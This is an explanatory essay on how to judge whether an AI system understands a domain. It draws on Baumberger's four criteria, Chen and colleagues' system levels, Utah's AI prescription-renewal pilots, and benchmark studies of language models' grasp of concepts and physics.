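# Graded and context-dependent criteria for judging whether an AI system understands a domain

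## What is being judged and what the four criteria are

Understanding a domain, such as medicine, contract law or mechanics, takes more than knowing facts about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes a textbook but understands very little. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now have to draw the same distinction for machines. One set of criteria comes from the philosophy of science. In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) proposed, with human scientists in mind, that someone understands a subject only if she relies on some theory of it (commitment). How well she understands it depends on how well she can use the theory (grasp), how well the theory fits the facts, and how good her grounds are for relying on it (justification).

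In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the procedure. A patient confirms her identity on a website and answers the chatbot's questions about her prescriptions and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database to make sure the prescription is valid. If nothing looks wrong, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers her to a doctor who works for the company. In the program's first phase, human doctors review every order, though in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

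Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, noted that the 190 refillable drugs include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, thought Doctronic had, if anything, been too cautious, because it often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors. Eleven members of the licensing board asked for a halt in March, but the state instead approved more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October on three, which could end with AI providing care plans and drugs that no human reviews.

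Smith's objection in Perrone's story comes close to the question of whether Doctronic understands the drugs it renews, though nobody asks this outright. A program that understood blood thinners would check for bleeding before renewing one for a patient with a new ulcer, while a program that only compares the request with an old prescription would renew it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) ask the question directly in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient and receives an intriguing diagnosis. To decide how far to trust it, she needs to know whether the model has worked out how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments connect, or is only repeating medical phrases.

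### The system and the target

"Does it understand?" is an incomplete question. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, gives it the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target, and both need to be specified. A target such as "language" could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other. The relevant sense of "understand" may also depend on the target, since understanding a programming language is probably different from understanding a person.

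Specifying the system takes as much care as specifying the target. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people specify it. Their examples mostly concern large language models, programs that learn from enormous bodies of text to predict what comes next.

| Level | What counts as the system | A question at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A technique or design, before anyone has trained an instance of it | Do large language models understand language? |
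| Trained | One or more base systems after training, with their contents frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? |
| Embedded | A trained system that draws on outside resources while it runs, such as tools, the internet or a person's instructions | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? |
| Distributed | Trained systems and resources taken together as one unit | Do GPT-4 and that person, as a unit, understand logic problems? |

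The same levels exist for people. A graduate who does logic with pencil and paper is an embedded system, and any understanding belongs to her. When someone asks whether the scientific community understands consciousness, the system is distributed, and no single scientist needs to have that understanding. The levels are harder to tell apart in commercial AI products, because what a company presents as one trained system may send each query to one of several models. Where outsiders cannot see the architecture, Chen and colleagues accept that researchers may have to judge whatever level they can access.

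Much of the older debate skipped this step. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in a non-trivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about a base system that might never exist, covered all of natural language, and left each respondent to decide what "non-trivial" meant. Two researchers could therefore give opposite answers without disagreeing about any fact, and neither answer would have helped a licensing board judge a particular product.

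Chen and colleagues do not discuss Doctronic, but their levels fit it well. The chatbot alone is a trained system, the chatbot with the pharmacy database is an embedded system, and the chatbot with the doctors who review its orders is a distributed system. A clean safety record from the first phase would reflect the work of the chatbot and doctors together. Once the doctors stop reviewing orders, the system is a different one, and the relevant figure is how often they had to overrule the chatbot.

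In Utah, too, the published evidence covers a different task from the one the system is meant to do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes that task as routine renewals that follow guidelines. As of July, the only publication about the technology was a paper on diagnosis by the company's own scientists. It found that Doctronic's diagnoses matched those of human doctors 80% of the time on the records of 500 telehealth consultations. Diagnosing a new complaint is different from judging whether an old prescription still suits a patient. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

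### Two ways to predict a fall

Even when the system and the target are both clear, what a test score shows is still an open question. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time.

LOOK-UP contains a finite table of measured distances that an object falls in given times, such as one second or two. EQUATION contains no measurements and computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 meters. The formula leaves out air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

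Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work and on how each scored, but disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. They disagree because they have different views of how the score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark prefers LOOK-UP, holding that the score *constitutes* understanding, meaning that to score well on the test is at least partly to understand. Dr Decode holds that the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its inner workings capture something about how falling produces the data.

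Dr Decode's position is a **model-based account**, on which understanding consists in a system's internals, such as its representations and procedures. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. In real AI systems, the usual candidate for such an internal representation is a *world model*, which preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects what the system does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of argument, based on the features and circuits that researchers have found inside language models.

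Model-based accounts need a criterion for which internal properties count, and the methods for finding those properties are often indirect and sometimes unreliable. These accounts also face an objection in principle, which is that an internal representation seems insufficient for understanding if it doesn't guide behavior. If a person's brain demonstrably encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she kept misapplying it, few people would say that she understood the law.

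On an **ability-based account**, understanding consists in what a system can do. Whether such an account favors LOOK-UP or EQUATION depends on which ability matters. If LOOK-UP's table lists only whole seconds, it can't answer a question about 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 meters. Someone who thinks the relevant ability is generalization, or getting new cases right, will prefer EQUATION without looking inside either program. Most AI researchers seem to think this way in practice, since they usually treat a model's test answers as evidence of some wider ability.

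It is hard to tell how broad a system's understanding is. EQUATION's successes might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum, and more testing narrows the possibilities but never fully settles the question. Test scores can also be misleading. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. One research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the right answer. When researchers altered the items to remove such cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

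BERT is long obsolete, and its failure is not evidence about the models of 2026, but people still make the faulty inference from a high score to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a present-day model that scores 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark, and observe that two models could share that score while one of them relied on shortcuts. The inference is safer when the test-taker is human. A law student's bar exam result is good evidence of legal understanding because it tends to come with knowledge and experience that the exam doesn't test. Chen and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for a machine.

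### Causal history, experience and the Chinese Room

Besides the right abilities or internal structure, some philosophers require the right causal history: the system must have acquired its model or skill through suitable contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the program in exactly the same state. Anyone who feels that the program understands Alex but not Alex B. is giving weight to history, since nothing else separates the two.

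The other requirement is subjective experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not had the experiences that go with the word, not that she is using it incorrectly. This requirement is most appealing when the thing to be understood is another person's grief or love, and there is no accepted way to measure whether a system meets it. Neither requirement is a full account of understanding, and each adds to a model-based or an ability-based account.

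John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, draws on several of these intuitions. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to work out fitting replies. The person seems to those outside to understand Chinese, but Searle claims that the person does not. A well-known reply is that Searle picked the wrong system and should ask whether the room as a whole, including the book, understands Chinese (in Chen and colleagues' terms, the room is a distributed system). Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with a machine that works through a series of look-up tables and so might mimic intelligence without understanding. Philosophers still disagree about what the room shows. The thought experiment may be persuasive partly because a Chinese speaker presumably feels something when reading the messages that the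 person with the book does not, and partly because people suspect that following the book is more like LOOK-UP than EQUATION.

Chen and colleagues leave the choice among these accounts to whoever makes the claim, and offer a five-step procedure that requires it. The procedure can be tried on another Utah pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes an agreement with the company Legion Health, whose AI may renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs that a patient already takes, but may not diagnose or start treatment. The first step is to specify the system, here the AI plus the staged review around it. The second is to specify the target, which is the continued suitability of a few drugs rather than psychiatry as a whole. The third is to say which notion of understanding is meant and whether history or experience matters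 to it. For refills, an ability-based notion may well be enough. The fourth is to compare the claim with the evidence and, where the evidence falls short, narrow the system or the target, which can mean starting over. The fifth is to give a verdict.

The choice at the third step can decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe for anxiety. They expect that even people who agree on all the empirical facts will disagree about deploying it, because those people differ on how the facts bear on understanding.

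### Understanding a whole subject

People use "understand" for several states. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger (2011) sorts them by grammar. One can understand *that* the train leaves in an hour, understand *why* the global mean temperature has increased, or understand *global warming*. Only the last takes a whole subject as its object. Philosophers call it **objectual understanding**, which means understanding a subject matter through a theory or model of it. For Baumberger, the subject matter can be a field such as genetics, a topic such as justice or a system such as a machine, and the theory can be a set of equations, a diagram or a historical narrative.

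Claims that an AI system understands medicine or contract law are of this kind, and they are harder to justify than a claim about one fact or one cause. Suppose a climate scientist tells you that the planet has warmed mainly because of greenhouse gases. If she is reliable, you now know why it has warmed. But you may still have no idea how the gases cause warming, or what would have happened at half the concentration. In that case, on Baumberger's view, you do not even understand why the planet has warmed, let alone understand climate change.

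Understanding a theory is also different from understanding a subject by means of it. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. A historian can understand phlogiston theory, but nobody can understand combustion in terms of it. Baumberger drew this distinction long before language models existed, but it matters for them in particular. A model's fluent explanation of a legal doctrine is evidence that the model understands the doctrine, but it leaves open how well the model understands the area of law.

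### Why Baumberger does not offer a definition

The traditional way to define understanding is to list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so one clear counterexample refutes the definition. Baumberger's 2011 paper did roughly this, treating commitment, grasp, fit with the facts and justification as parts of a definition. By 2019 he had abandoned this approach. He thought that conditions met in every case of understanding would describe only a minimal kind, too thin to capture what science achieves, and that meeting them would hardly be enough where standards are high. He also thought the debate risked becoming unproductive, because philosophers traded counterexamples without having agreed on what a good account should do.

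So he turned to a method from Rudolf Carnap, the twentieth-century philosopher of science. An **explication** replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated theoretical purpose. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that excludes them. Carnap judged an explication by four standards, all matters of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters. It should also be exact, and fruitful in the sense that people can use it to state many general truths. The fourth standard, simplicity, matters only when choosing between concepts that do equally well on the other three.

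Under this method, a counterexample does not automatically refute a concept. One can either revise the concept or reclassify the case, depending on the purpose. Baumberger's purpose was to make sense of understanding as something science achieves and aims at. He is therefore prepared, for example, to deny that higher animals understand if they cannot meet all of his conditions, even where people are inclined to say that they do.

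Another reason Baumberger avoided the usual kind of definition is how it handles degrees. Nearly everyone accepts that understanding comes in degrees, yet most accounts define plain understanding first and add the degrees afterwards. Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, starts from a minimal kind of understanding that young children and higher animals can have, and then says how to improve on it. Baumberger objects that if the minimal conditions leave out some of the ways in which understanding can be better or worse, good understanding starts to look like understanding plus something else. He adds that if the conditions include all of those ways and every case must meet them all, they are too strict.

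Other philosophers start by defining maximal understanding. Kareem Khalifa identifies it with knowing the best explanation of a phenomenon, and Christoph Kelp with complete and perfectly connected knowledge of the phenomenon. Baumberger doubts that maximal understanding is of the same type in every context, since some phenomena may have no explanation and still be understandable. He prefers to say directly what it takes to understand something to a given degree.

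### The four criteria

His formula has one requirement and three scales. An agent understands a subject matter through a theory *only if* she commits herself sufficiently to that theory as a theory of the subject. Provided she does, her understanding is as good as these three things are:

1. her grasp of the theory;
2. the theory's fit with the facts, which Baumberger calls its rightness;
3. the justification of her commitment to it.

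His example is a climate scientist who understands climate change through a global circulation model, a large set of equations for the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and land.

The model **fits the facts** if it represents well enough the processes that make a difference to how the climate behaves. It need not be literally true. It can leave out the carbon cycle and approximate the formation of clouds, which happens on a scale too small for the model to resolve.

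The scientist **grasps** the model if she can use it, which means running it on a computer and interpreting the results to answer questions such as how the climate would develop if greenhouse gas concentrations rose, leveled off or fell, or how much of the last fifty years' warming people have caused. With a better grasp, she can also predict roughly how changing a component of the model would change the results, before running it.

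**Commitment** means that she is both able and disposed to use the model when a question about the climate calls for it. She does not have to believe it. She knows that parts of it are false but accepts it as good enough for certain purposes, so she may rely on it for the average global temperature in 2100 but not for rainfall around the Mediterranean.

Her commitment has **justification** if it comes from a reliable evaluation of the model. She should have reasons to think that the model's results match the available data and agree with those of differently built models, and that established physics supports its equations.

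To show that a criterion comes in degrees, Baumberger compares cases that differ only on that criterion. For example, two scientists may have the same model and equally good grounds for using it, but only one can foresee what a change to the model would do. She has the better understanding, and the reason must be her better grasp of the model. Similar comparisons work for fit and justification. In practice, the criteria often conflict. A more faithful climate model may be so complicated that scientists grasp it less well, and it may include processes that nobody has observed for long enough to check.

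Commitment, like the other three criteria, comes in degrees, but a scientist who relies on her model more stubbornly does not understand the climate any better as a result. Baumberger therefore treats commitment only as a requirement for understanding, not as a measure of its degree. He supports this requirement less well than the others. He concedes that it is hard to find a case showing that commitment is necessary, because people who lack it usually also lack justification or have a theory that does not fit the facts. In a 2017 paper with Georg Brun, he still treated all four criteria as scales for measuring understanding.

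An agent who meets the commitment condition and does at all well on one of the scales has minimal understanding. This is hardly ever enough for an *outright attribution*, a statement that she understands the subject, with no mention of degree. How much is enough depends on the context.

### From scientists to machines

Baumberger wrote about human inquirers, though he allows the agent to be a research group or a scientist together with a computer. He shaped his criteria to permit this by treating grasp as a set of abilities and commitment as a policy of using the theory, so neither has to be a state of one person's mind. He never treats a computer on its own as the agent, so applying the criteria to an AI system extends his account.

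The extension needs something to take the place of the theory. A neural network has only what training has produced in it, whereas a climate scientist can point to her model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a candidate, an internal model. On his account, an agent understands a property of a target when it contains a model that tracks real regularities in the target, is stably connected to it and supports reliable predictions. This account is also an explication, and it too treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that has only memorized its training data has no understanding, while one whose model compactly captures what depends on what, and predicts well under many conditions, has a great deal.

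Freeborn's concept is meant to cover both machines and people, and it leaves out the commitment and justification that Baumberger's includes. He sets language models aside as a separate case. For them, he argues, one would first have to ask whether they understand human language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world it describes. Anyone judging a medical chatbot has to ask both questions.

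The four criteria also don't match the accounts of machine understanding one to one. Neither Baumberger nor Chen and colleagues compare the two schemes, but grasp clearly belongs with the ability-based accounts, and fit with the facts is closer to the model-based ones, at least if the theory is something inside the machine. Justification overlaps with the demand for a proper causal history, because it depends partly on how reliably the agent arrived at the theory. Subjective experience has no counterpart among the four criteria.

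Carnap judges an explication by how well it serves a purpose, so the extension needs its own justification. A concept that makes sense of climate science may be of little use to a medical board. One reason to expect the extension to be useful is that an evaluator can score the criteria separately, without inferring one ability from another. That inference usually works for people because, as Queloz and Beckmann point out, the abilities that make up understanding tend to occur together. Someone who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and diagnose it. In language models, the inference is unreliable.

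## Grasp: whether the system can use what it has learned

Teachers put unfamiliar problems on exams to find out whether a student can use a theory or has only memorized it. Baumberger builds his account of grasp on this practice, holding that the better someone can apply a theory to actual and counterfactual cases, the better she grasps it. He distinguishes two levels of ability and takes their names from the philosopher Mark Newman.

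A minimal grasp consists of **comprehension abilities**. Someone with a minimal grasp can't apply the theory herself, but she can follow another person's application of it and restate it in her own words. To do this, she has to see how the parts of the theory fit together and why the result follows. A good grasp consists of **problem-solving abilities**, which let someone apply the theory to new cases without help.

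Take a weight on a 5-meter string. For small swings, the time it needs to swing out and back is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which gives about 4.5 seconds. A student with a minimal grasp can follow her teacher through this calculation and explain it to a friend. With a better grasp, she can do the calculation for another length. But people can often get the right number without understanding it, so Baumberger also looks for the ability to estimate what follows from a theory without calculating, and for a sense of where the theory stops applying. A student with both would say at once that the pendulum swings more slowly on the Moon. She would also know not to trust the formula for wide swings. (If she pulls the weight out to 90 degrees, each swing takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts.)

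People can usually restate a theory before they can solve problems with it. A language model has trained on many restatements of the standard theories, so a good summary from a model is weaker evidence that it can use the theory than the same summary from a student would be.

### Estimating without calculating

The emphasis on rough estimates comes from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the data, is internally consistent and rests on an *intelligible* theory. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) quotes this test and builds on it. Passing the test is enough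 to show that a theory is intelligible, but a theory that fails may still be intelligible, since there may be other signs. The test suits mathematical theories, such as those of physics, better than others.

Baumberger cites evidence that qualitative problems separate experts from novices. Most novices who can solve quantitative problems nearly as well as their teachers fail at qualitative ones. One would expect this test to be even more useful for computers, which calculate easily, though the results below complicate that expectation.

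### What, why and what if

In a 2024 paper, Barman and his co-authors, including De Regt, turn De Regt's account into a way of testing both machines and people. They take an ability-based view of understanding, partly because teachers grade students on their answers, not on how their brains work. They also cite Baumberger to support treating understanding as a matter of degree.

On their account, how well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on three things: whether it has a complete enough representation of the phenomenon, whether it can produce consistent and accurate explanations, and whether it can correctly infer how things would be different under other conditions. They propose a kind of question for each. For the pendulum, the questions might be these:

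| Kind | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What-question | What determines how long a small swing takes? | The length of the string and the strength of gravity |
| Why-question | Why doesn't a heavier weight swing faster? | Gravity pulls harder on it, but it is harder to accelerate in the same proportion |
| What-if question | What would happen on the Moon? | Each swing would take longer (about 11 seconds instead of 4.5), because gravity is weaker |

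An agent can answer a what-question by retrieving information from memory or the internet, but to answer a why-question it must organize information into an explanation. Why-questions can be about a single fact, a contrast (why patient A recovered and patient B did not) or a resemblance (why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate). Barman and colleagues recommend asking many why-questions whose answers are hard to find, so that an agent can't get full marks by repeating memorized explanations.

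What-if questions require the agent to have a good explanation and to know when it applies. Some change a quantity inside the model, such as gravity or the length of the string. Others introduce something from outside it, such as the string breaking. Alan Smith's worry about Utah's prescription chatbot leads to a question of the second kind: what would happen if a patient on blood thinners developed an ulcer?

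A reviewer objected that the what-if questions would be enough by themselves. Barman and colleagues agree that someone who can answer them should also be able to answer why-questions, but they point out that an agent might explain a phenomenon correctly and still be unable to say what a change would do. They consider this a less sophisticated form of understanding. If evaluators asked only what-if questions, such an agent would score zero, the same as one that knew nothing, and they couldn't see how close it was to the next level.

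This is a good reason to keep all three levels, but the assumption that the higher ones include the lower ones is doubtful for machines. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far an object falls, can answer "What if it fell for three seconds longer?" but can't answer any why-question. Human science has similar cases, such as the eighteenth-century biologists Baumberger discusses, who classified animals by anatomy and could correctly predict features they could not explain. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that a system that answers what-if questions well can also explain its answers, and it makes sense to report the three scores separately.

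It can also be hard to tell which kind of question a question is. A system that has read many physics textbooks may have seen the Moon question hundreds of times. For that system it is a what-question, because the system can answer it by retrieval alone.

Teaching offers another possible test. Mario Krenn and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an AI has scientific understanding if it can teach a theory to a human student so well that a referee can't tell the student's explanations from the teacher's. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may fail because the student is bad, and that a confused teacher may pass if the student is also confused and gives equally poor explanations. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, using different questions, and test the teacher separately.

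### What became of the proposed benchmark

The 2024 paper called on scientific communities to write such tests and combine them into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark (SUB), which independent experts would supervise. It appears not to exist yet. The closest thing to it is the physics framework in *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which includes some sample questions and invites physicists to contribute more.

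The framework follows the earlier scheme only loosely. Its multiple-choice questions, derivations with a single correct answer, and programming challenges differ in format rather than in level of understanding. Experts rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, and a model's score for understanding depends on the ratings of the questions it gets right. Barman and colleagues reason that lucky guesses and flawed reasoning are less likely to succeed on problems that need more steps. That is plausible for derivations, but a question can also be difficult because it depends on an obscure fact, in which case a correct answer shows only good memory.

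The sample questions were too easy to separate the models. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered two multiple-choice questions and two derivations correctly. In a harder programming challenge, models had to write a program to pick out particle collisions that produce four top quarks, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best program, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.847, while the best specialized physics model scored 0.873. This shows that Gemini could apply machine learning to physics data, but it is little evidence of whether it could explain why top quarks behave as they do.

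### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of the gap between stating a concept and using it. The paper begins with the puzzle of why teachers trust a few exam questions about haikus when nobody could ask a student every possible one.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if only people who have understood the concept can answer all of them correctly.

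More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every definition or example that counts as valid under that interpretation and 0 to all others. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of items S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere. This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h, so if a language model can have an interpretation outside that set, it might agree with f* on all of S and be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this **potemkin understanding**, after the fake villages with impressive facades. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a blank in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and, when asked, answered that the word didn't rhyme.

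To find out how common this is, they used definitions as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They then asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, it got three further tasks:

- **Classify:** decide whether something is an example of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts in which experts had looked for biases.
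- **Generate:** produce an example that meets extra constraints, such as a piece about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong. A model could get half of the classification questions right by guessing, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task. A score of 1 therefore means no better than chance. They did the same for the incoherence scores in the last column, which come from a separate test.

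| Model | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit | Incoherence (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
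| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

After defining a concept correctly, the models got about 28% of classifications wrong, and 40% of the generating and editing tasks. Results varied widely between subjects. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory. But some of the game theory tasks were fiddly. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model that could recognize a Pareto-optimal outcome could still fail by losing track of the numbers.

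The incoherence test was meant to show whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas, or inconsistent ones. The researchers asked each model for five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own output and asked whether it was an example of the concept. They tested the original seven models plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. They report scores from 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest overall score in their table is 0.03, for o3-mini. GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means that its two answers conflicted in 32% of cases.

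A model can have a low incoherence score and still be wrong. A model with a consistently wrong idea of slant rhyme would get a perfect score of zero. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it got more than half of its edits wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a method that needs no human graders. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, they had it write related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. They also had it grade versions of the answers to which it had deliberately added an error. The grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on potemkins, because the method misses cases where a model wrongly accepts its own bad answer.

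### Criticisms of the study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the keystone idea on the grounds that students memorize definitions to pass exams. If people can define things that they can't use, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the argument that human exams are invalid for machines loses much of its support. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystones, which added several classification questions to the definition, and found that passing them made later success only slightly more likely. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time.

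The paper also has no human comparison group, which is a serious weakness. It gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but it doesn't measure how often people define a concept correctly and then misapply it. The LessWrong author guesses that people do this less often than the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalize badly. That seems fair, because a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, however people would have scored.

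The post also objects that doubling makes the numbers look worse, so it halves them all. Halving is right for classification but wrong for generating and editing, where the original rates weren't doubled. The post's objection to using Reddit posts is more persuasive. Whether a stranger's account of a quarrel shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, and the correct answer was whichever one at least two of three experts chose. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

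Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026, so its error rates describe systems that are now old.

### Newer models and harder tests

Later studies used different tasks, so it is impossible to say how much the gap has narrowed. In one, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, GPT-5 scored 86% on exam-style science questions but 60% to 75%, depending on the field, on questions set in research scenarios.

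*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines a similar gap for social situations, as a model's accuracy at identifying what someone believes, feels or intends minus its accuracy at using that to predict or judge behavior. The gap can be close to zero whether a model is good or bad at both, so the paper also reports the two accuracies. The applied questions also require common sense and knowledge of causes, so a model could do worse on them because it lacks these, rather than because it fails to use what it has identified.

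*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tries to separate such causes. AI agents in the building game Minecraft had to discover how a mechanism works and then build something that used it, such as a circuit that carries a signal. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26% of the time. Hints about what to look for roughly doubled every model's success rate without giving away the solution, so much of the difficulty was in discovering how the mechanisms worked. But even with the hints, the best models failed about half the time, and some of the circuits they built looked correct but didn't work.

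The most direct test of grasp in 2026 models changes the laws of physics to avoid memorized answers. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plain-language descriptions of events in three unfamiliar worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart moves only while someone pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

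Each model first worked out rules from the descriptions, then put them into a usable form, predicted what would happen in new situations, and finally reviewed its own work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a new session, so only the written output carried over. A run passed if it succeeded at all of the first three stages. Across the three models, 6 of 15 runs passed in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world, and none of 15 in Decay World.

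In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to the equations of real physics. Baumberger describes the opposite pattern in novices, who can calculate but struggle with qualitative problems. The models did rather well by de Regt's criterion, but a correct direction is weaker evidence here than it would be for a student. Real and invented physics may agree that a harder push makes a cart go faster and differ only on how much, so a model that never stopped using real physics could still get the direction right.

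In each of the three worlds, the model's self-reviews reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

It is less clear what Zhang's results mean for ordinary physics. They measure how well a model can pick up a new theory and keep to it, and a model could be bad at this and still apply Newton's laws very well. Baumberger's counterfactual cases mostly involve different conditions under the same theory, such as a higher concentration of greenhouse gases. Such cases are more relevant to whether a system understands mechanics, although memorization is harder to rule out in them.

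In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions about the real world, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Such questions have many acceptable answers, so the researchers graded the reasoning. Half the score is the share of causal links in an answer that the text clearly supports. The other half rates how well the answer sticks to the premise, covers the important mechanisms and handles uncertainty. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the lowest score was 52.0. All six models did better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones.

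The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Drifting from the premise was less common, occurring in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models' weak answers.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of grasp. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the first half of the score measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether its causal claims are true. An answer that leaves out an obvious step loses points even if its conclusion is right. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, though its scores agreed fairly well with human graders' scores (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between humans). The main results include no answers from people, so they don't show whether a good historian or engineer would score higher than 64.6.

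### Whether human tests can measure grasp in machines

Barman and colleagues hold that evaluators should judge machines by the same principles as people, while Mancoridis and colleagues argue that tests designed for people may be invalid for machines. These positions are compatible. Evaluators can judge both people and machines by what they can do and still need different tests for each, because a short exam relies on knowing which mistakes the test-taker is likely to make.

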